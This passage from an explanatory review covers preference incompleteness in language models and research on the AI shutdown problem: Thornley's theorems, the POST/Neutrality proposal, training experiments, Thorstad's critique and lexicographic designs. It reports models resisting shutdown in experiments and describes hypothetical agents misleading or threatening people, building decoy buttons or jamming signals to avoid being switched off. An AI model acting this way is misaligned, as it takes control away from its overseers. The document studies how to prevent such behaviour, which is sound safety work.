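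Chawla and colleagues measured the average shortfall from the rule and subtracted the shortfall expected by chance under a single score. With the prompt and order held fixed, the typical excess in the car dilemmas ranged from 2.6 percentage points for GPT-OSS to 9.2 for OLMo 3 7B. All these tests were statistically significant, but the smallest excess in any task, 0.02 points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations, is too small to matter much in practice.

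They then fitted a mixture of up to five Bradley–Terry rankings, in which each answer comes from one ranking or occasionally from a coin toss. The table shows the effective number of rankings, which is 1 if a single ranking has all the weight and 5 if five share it equally. Asterisks mark fits that did not converge well.

| Model | Car dilemmas | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
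| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 1.64* | 2.99 | 4.08 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.00 | 2.18 | 1.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 3.49* | 4.86 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 1.88 | 3.03 | 4.48 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 2.97* |

Chawla and colleagues checked that the extra rankings were not just fitting noise by hiding a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicting them from the rest. In most cases, the mixture did at least as well as a single ranking. Its advantage was largest for the car dilemmas and half-lives, and small or absent for jokes and populations.

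An agent's choices can fit several rankings without reflecting several sets of values. DeepSeek-R1 placed Denver, the 19th largest US city, third in two of its rankings and 41st in the one with the most weight, which looks like confusion about one fact. The car dilemmas are better evidence of values, and human answers to them also split into three rankings. The one with the most weight, 59 per cent, prioritises children and pregnant women, and Gemma 4's single ranking resembles it. Another, with 26 per cent, prioritises doctors and executives. The human rankings may come from different people, whereas a language model's rankings all come from the same model.

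The mixture also leaves some of the intransitivity unexplained. The shortfall in OLMo 3's choices about half-lives was 7.7 percentage points larger than expected, yet the fit gave all the weight to one ranking, and a single ranking cannot produce such a pattern. Chawla and colleagues note that noise correlated between items could be mistaken for several rankings. A more direct check would be the test for mixtures of transitive rankings that Regenwetter and colleagues applied to people's choices between gambles.

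The models, like most human annotators, could not decline to choose. A model that weighs two considerations differently from one answer to the next would produce a mixture of rankings, as the person with two utilities does. Allowing "incomparable" as an answer would show whether the pairs on which the rankings disagree are the same ones the model would leave unranked.

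## Incomplete preferences as a design for agents that accept shutdown

A designer can also deliberately leave a gap in a robot's preferences so that it has no reason to care when people switch it off. Suppose a courier robot has a shutdown button and values only the number of parcels it delivers. It will have delivered three parcels if someone presses the button at noon and eight by evening if nobody does, so it has a reason to keep people away from the button. The designer could reward it for shutting down at noon, but a reward worth more than five parcels would give it a reason to get someone to press the button. Only a reward worth exactly five parcels would leave it with no reason to interfere, and one extra parcel in the van would give it a reason again.

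### Why a complete ranking leads to interference

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proves three theorems about this difficulty. In the first, an agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. Its action changes the probability of a press but not what follows in either case. The theorem has six premises:

1. The agent's preference between two lotteries does not depend on what else is on the menu.
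2. It uses backward induction, at least one step ahead.
3. It is indifferent between histories that differ only in whether it tried to influence the button.
4. It does not care about shifts of probability between outcomes it finds equally good.
5. Its preferences are transitive.
6. It prefers x to y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of x (and otherwise y) to a lower one.

An agent that meets these premises will always try to cause a press if it prefers the outcome with one, and to prevent a press if it prefers the outcome without one. For example, if interfering lowers the chance of a press from 50 to 10 per cent, the courier's chance of delivering eight parcels rises from 50 to 90 per cent.

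The second theorem suggests that useful agents will often have such a preference. It assumes completeness, transitivity and preferences that don't depend on the menu. An agent that lacks a preference between two lotteries must then be indifferent, so any improvement to one makes it better than the other. Thornley imagines an agent that looks for facts. Its history, meaning everything that happens until it shuts down, can be short or long, and it finds between zero and five facts. If it prefers more facts when the length is the same, each short history is exactly as good as at most one long history. The agent therefore has a preference in at least 30 of the 36 short-long pairs.

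Interfering usually takes time or energy, but the third theorem shows that an agent with complete and transitive preferences will sometimes spend that time or energy if it is at all patient. Suppose the fact-finder would rather find 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today, and is indifferent between shutting down tonight and running through tomorrow without finding anything. It must then prefer finding 101 facts tomorrow to finding 50 today and shutting down tonight, so it would give up all of today's facts to keep running.

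Thornley doubts that training the agent to dislike interfering with the button would work reliably, because the agent could also mislead people, threaten them or build a decoy button. A designer who trained against each of these behaviours could not tell whether the agent had learned a general aversion or had only learned to avoid those specific behaviours. The aversion might also be too weak to outweigh an unusually good opportunity.

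### Gaps between histories of different lengths

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes giving up completeness instead. The agent should have preferences between many pairs of same-length histories, but none between histories of different lengths. Thornley calls this condition Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST.

The table compares a courier that meets this condition with one that has complete preferences and happens to be indifferent between the first pair:

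| Options | Complete preferences | POST |
|---|---|---|
| Noon with 3 parcels, or evening with 8 | No preference | No preference |
| Noon with 3 parcels, or evening with 9 | Evening | No preference |
| Noon with 4 parcels, or evening with 8 | Noon | No preference |
| Evening with 8 parcels, or evening with 9 | 9 parcels | 9 parcels |

One extra parcel would create a preference if the agent were indifferent between the two options, but it doesn't when the agent has a preferential gap. This gap is also wider than the one between routes A and B. A large enough improvement to A would make it better than B on both scores, whereas under POST no number of extra parcels creates a preference between shutdown at noon and shutdown in the evening.

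Thornley defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses the first, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. Thornley argues that this doesn't mean the courier would choose at random whether to resist shutdown, because a capable agent in the real world never chooses between fixed lengths. Whatever it does, it has some chance of an early shutdown and some chance of a late one, so it needs preferences between lotteries over lengths.

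To get from POST to these preferences, Thornley assumes that an agent won't pay to shift probability between things it has no preference between. Someone who is happy to let a wheel pick their ice cream won't bribe the shopkeeper to bias the wheel. With some further conditions, this implies what Thornley calls Neutrality: if two options can lead to the same lengths, the agent chooses one that is better given some length and at least as good given every other. Here is a choice for an agent that only wants to make paperclips:

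| Action | Chance of early shutdown | Paperclips if early | Paperclips if late | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 90% | 1 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 10% | 0 | 2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximised the average would resist, but a neutral agent allows shutdown because resisting leaves it with one fewer paperclip whether shutdown comes early or late. Thornley thinks almost all resistance has this form, since effort used to resist can't be used for anything else. One exception is accidental resistance, such as building a factory on top of the shutdown button. Designers can guard against this by providing several ways to shut the agent down.

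A harder exception arises if the agent would take successful resistance as evidence of its own power. Suppose it expects to make ten paperclips if it resists and shutdown comes late. Resisting is then worse given an early shutdown and better given a late one, so Neutrality doesn't determine whether the agent resists.

Having no preferences between trajectories of different lengths would also make the agent less useful, because many investments pay off only if the agent keeps running. Thornley therefore derives a stronger condition, Neutrality+, under which the agent adds up an option's expected utilities for each length without weighting them by how likely each length is. Suppose there are two possible lengths, and the agent can either earn its user $1 now or invest to earn $3 later if it is still running. The first option totals $2, because the user has the dollar at either length, and the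 second totals $3, so the agent invests.

If a paperclip counts equally at either length, however, the agent that expects ten paperclips should resist under the same rule, because resisting scores 10 and not resisting scores 4. Thornley replies that surviving after hardly trying would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent would score higher still by resisting with very little effort, which would hardly change its chance of surviving. This is plausible, but it depends on what the agent infers from its own survival. The rule can also lead to bad investment decisions. If the later payment were $1.50, the agent would take the dollar now, even if it had a 99 per cent chance of still running. A designer can correct this in training by giving later histories a larger scale, but that builds in a guess about when shutdown will come.

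### Rewarding random lengths

In a standard Markov decision process, some optimal policy never randomises, so ordinary training gives an agent no reason to choose lengths at random. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, introduced a reward that does. The agent goes through the same environment many times and cannot remember which lengths it chose before. Its reward on run i is

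λ^(n − (i − 1)/k) × c/m,

where c is its score, m is the highest possible score for the length it chose, k is the number of available lengths, n is how often it has already chosen this length, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1. Dividing by m removes the advantage of a longer run, and the first factor penalises repetition.

Suppose there are two lengths, λ is 0.9, and the agent always gets the highest score for its length. Its first run earns 1. On the second, repeating the length earns about 0.95 and switching earns about 1.05. Always choosing the same length earns about 1.95 over two runs, while tossing a coin earns slightly over 2 on average. Alternating would earn more, but the agent can't remember which length it chose on the first run.

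The experiments used gridworlds, in which an agent moves between squares to collect coins and can step on a button that delays shutdown. Usefulness is the average share of the best possible score that the agent achieves for the episode length it ends up with. The neutrality score is the entropy of the agent's choice of episode length. With two possible lengths, it ranges from 0 if the agent always chooses the same one to 1 if it chooses each half the time. Simple agents learned to do well on both measures.

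Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended the method to deep reinforcement learning and language models. An October 2026 update, also called *Towards shutdownable agents*, gives results in unfamiliar gridworlds for agents trained with two standard learning algorithms. With an ordinary reward, the agents scored 0 for Neutrality and 0.67 and 0.64 for Usefulness. With the new reward, they scored 0.75 and 0.77 for Neutrality and both scored 0.74 for Usefulness. Agents trained with the ordinary reward were more useful in the gridworlds they had trained on, so randomness may have helped the other agents in unfamiliar gridworlds by preventing overfitting.

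The update also replaces the first language-model results, which depended partly on the order of the options. Researchers trained four models on 2,048 prompts, most of which offered a choice between better and worse work at each of two shutdown times. They then tested whether the models would accept lower-quality work in order to influence shutdown. In one prompt, a legal brief would score 3 after an early shutdown and 9 after a late one, with a 35 per cent chance of the late one. The model could raise this chance to 75 per cent by diverting time from the brief, which would lower both scores by 2. Doing so raises the average score from 5.1 to 5.5, but a neutral agent would decline.

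In each cell, the first figure is for the ordinary reward and the second for the new one:

| Model | Neutrality score | Paid to influence shutdown | Paid when the average gain was small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.03, 0.80 | 87%, 68% | 71%, 45% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.02, 0.76 | 98%, 93% | 91%, 73% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 0.06, 0.65 | 86%, 66% | 76%, 48% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.04, 0.88 | 94%, 75% | 93%, 71% |

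Usefulness stayed at 0.99 or above. The effect on shutdown choices is probably not just noise, because noise would push the rates towards 50 per cent, and two models fell below that when the gain was small. Also, all four models still influenced shutdown in at least 94 per cent of answers when doing so improved their work at one or more lengths and didn't worsen it at any.

But the trained models still gave something up to influence shutdown in most of their answers on the main test. With eight answers per prompt, a model that tossed a fair coin would score about 0.90 for Neutrality, so gpt-oss-20b's score was close to the maximum. Yet it gave something up to influence shutdown three times out of four. Choosing lengths at random was therefore not enough to produce Neutrality in Thornley's sense. The model must fail at least one of the further conditions that Thornley expects competent agents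 to meet without special training.

### Will the trait generalise and last?

Thornley hopes that POST will be easier to instil than good values, because it is a simple condition and a program can easily measure how long a run lasted. Nobody has to judge whether an action counts as manipulation. The language models' choices only partly support this, since training carried over weakly from fixed lengths to probabilities. The update lists a comparison with other traits as future work. All the language-model tests were questions about imaginary tasks, so they don't show what an agent would do with a real off-switch.

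An agent might also build other agents that resist shutdown for it. Thornley argues that the agent's easiest way to get help would be to copy itself, and that the copies would share its neutrality. Changing their preferences without damaging their abilities would require a new training process, which people could watch for.

A neutral agent can avoid money pumps by sticking to a plan, so money pumps give it no reason to complete its preferences, but competition between policies could still eliminate neutrality. Suppose a short run yields one coin and a long run yields 100. An ordinary agent collects 100, while a perfectly neutral one, choosing each length half the time, averages 50.5. A developer who kept the policies that collected the most coins would eliminate the neutral ones. Selecting on Usefulness would not, because both policies score 1. Whether neutrality lasts could therefore depend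 on what developers reward after the initial training.

### Was the problem well posed?

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that the first theorem leaves out the request to shut down. Thorstad's dog would rather eat what he finds on a walk than leave it, but drops it when told to. An agent could likewise prefer to keep running but prefer to stop when asked. The request is evidence that continuing would be harmful, which is also why the robot in the assistance game defers. An agent that cares about people's wishes is not indifferent between respecting a request and evading it, so it violates the theorem's premise about attempts to influence the button.

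Thornley's proposal is for agents that have not learned to care about people's wishes. Thorstad accepts that full alignment may be hard, but thinks an agent would have to be far worse than imperfectly aligned to cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning. This is a good objection to using the theorem as evidence that such agents are likely, but a weaker objection to preparing for them, since a safeguard can be worth having even if people seldom need it.

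Experiments with language models do not settle how likely such agents are. Thorstad discusses a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who told 13 models partway through a series of maths problems that asking for the next one would shut them down. The three most capable kept going in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. Telling these models to allow shutdown cut this to 2 per cent or less in two of them, but only to 72 per cent in the third, Grok 4. Other researchers found that resistance disappeared in three leading models when the instructions explained how to comply, so some of the resistance may have come from confusion about the task.

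A commenter on *The shutdown problem*, an online post about the theorems, suggests making instruction-following the agent's main goal, so that shutting down on request never conflicts with it. This would avoid the problem if training succeeded, but the designer would again have to check that the agent had learned to follow instructions in general, including instructions to shut down.

Thorstad also objects that a neutral agent reasons like someone who decides not to pay their taxes because, whether or not they go to jail, they will be better off not having paid. This ignores that paying makes jail less likely. Thornley had already replied to a similar example, arguing that the taxpayer goes wrong because they prefer paying and staying free to keeping the money and going to jail, whereas a neutral agent has no corresponding preference for a longer history. This defends the agent's reasoning,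 but its user may well prefer a longer history. For instance, if the designer counts a flat battery as a shutdown, a neutral courier may refuse to spend ten minutes recharging. To avoid this, the designer would have to treat a flat battery as a pause.

### Putting shutdown first

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* offers a solution that doesn't need gaps between lengths. If a person's preferences about shutdown and about the task are independent, her utility is the sum of a term for each. Suppose obeying a shutdown instruction is worth 1,000 and each delivered parcel is worth 10. A robot maximizing this sum would evade the instruction if doing so let it deliver 101 more parcels. A larger bonus for obeying only raises the number of parcels needed to outweigh it.

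Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon therefore use a lexicographic rule that puts the instruction first and the task second. Whether the robot respects the instruction depends on what the person said. She prefers the robot off if she says "shut down" and on if she says "don't shut down". They note that this dependence is simple to state but hard to learn from preference data.

The robot can still rank any two actions, so its preferences can be complete. But they violate the Archimedean axiom, a form of continuity that rules out infinitely large differences in value. For example, the robot prefers obeying after three deliveries to any gamble between obeying after eight deliveries and evading shutdown, however small the chance of evading. Thornley's agent instead has incomplete preferences, because it does not rank histories of different lengths. Among histories of the same length, it can satisfy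 both completeness and continuity.

The robot's first criterion has to cover more than obeying the instructions it receives. Otherwise jamming the radio scores the same as listening, and the task breaks the tie in favour of jamming. The designer must therefore define interference, which was also the difficulty with training an aversion to it. The two designs also behave differently if the button breaks. A neutral agent won't give up anything to repair it, because the repair would make early shutdown more likely. A robot whose first criterion is the chance of obeying will repair it, however many deliveries it has to give up.

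The drawback is the same as when the courier put safety before speed. The lower objective matters only when options tie on the higher one, and ties are rare when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose the robot ranks routes first by the probability that it will receive and obey an instruction. If this is 99.9 per cent on the coast road and 99.8 per cent by the bridge, it takes the coast road however many parcels arrive late. It might raise the probability further by waiting beside the button at the depot, in which case it would deliver nothing.

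The designer could treat all probabilities of obeying above 99 per cent as equal, which would create many ties and let the task affect the robot's choices again. But within that range, the robot would accept a lower chance of obeying for the slightest gain in deliveries.
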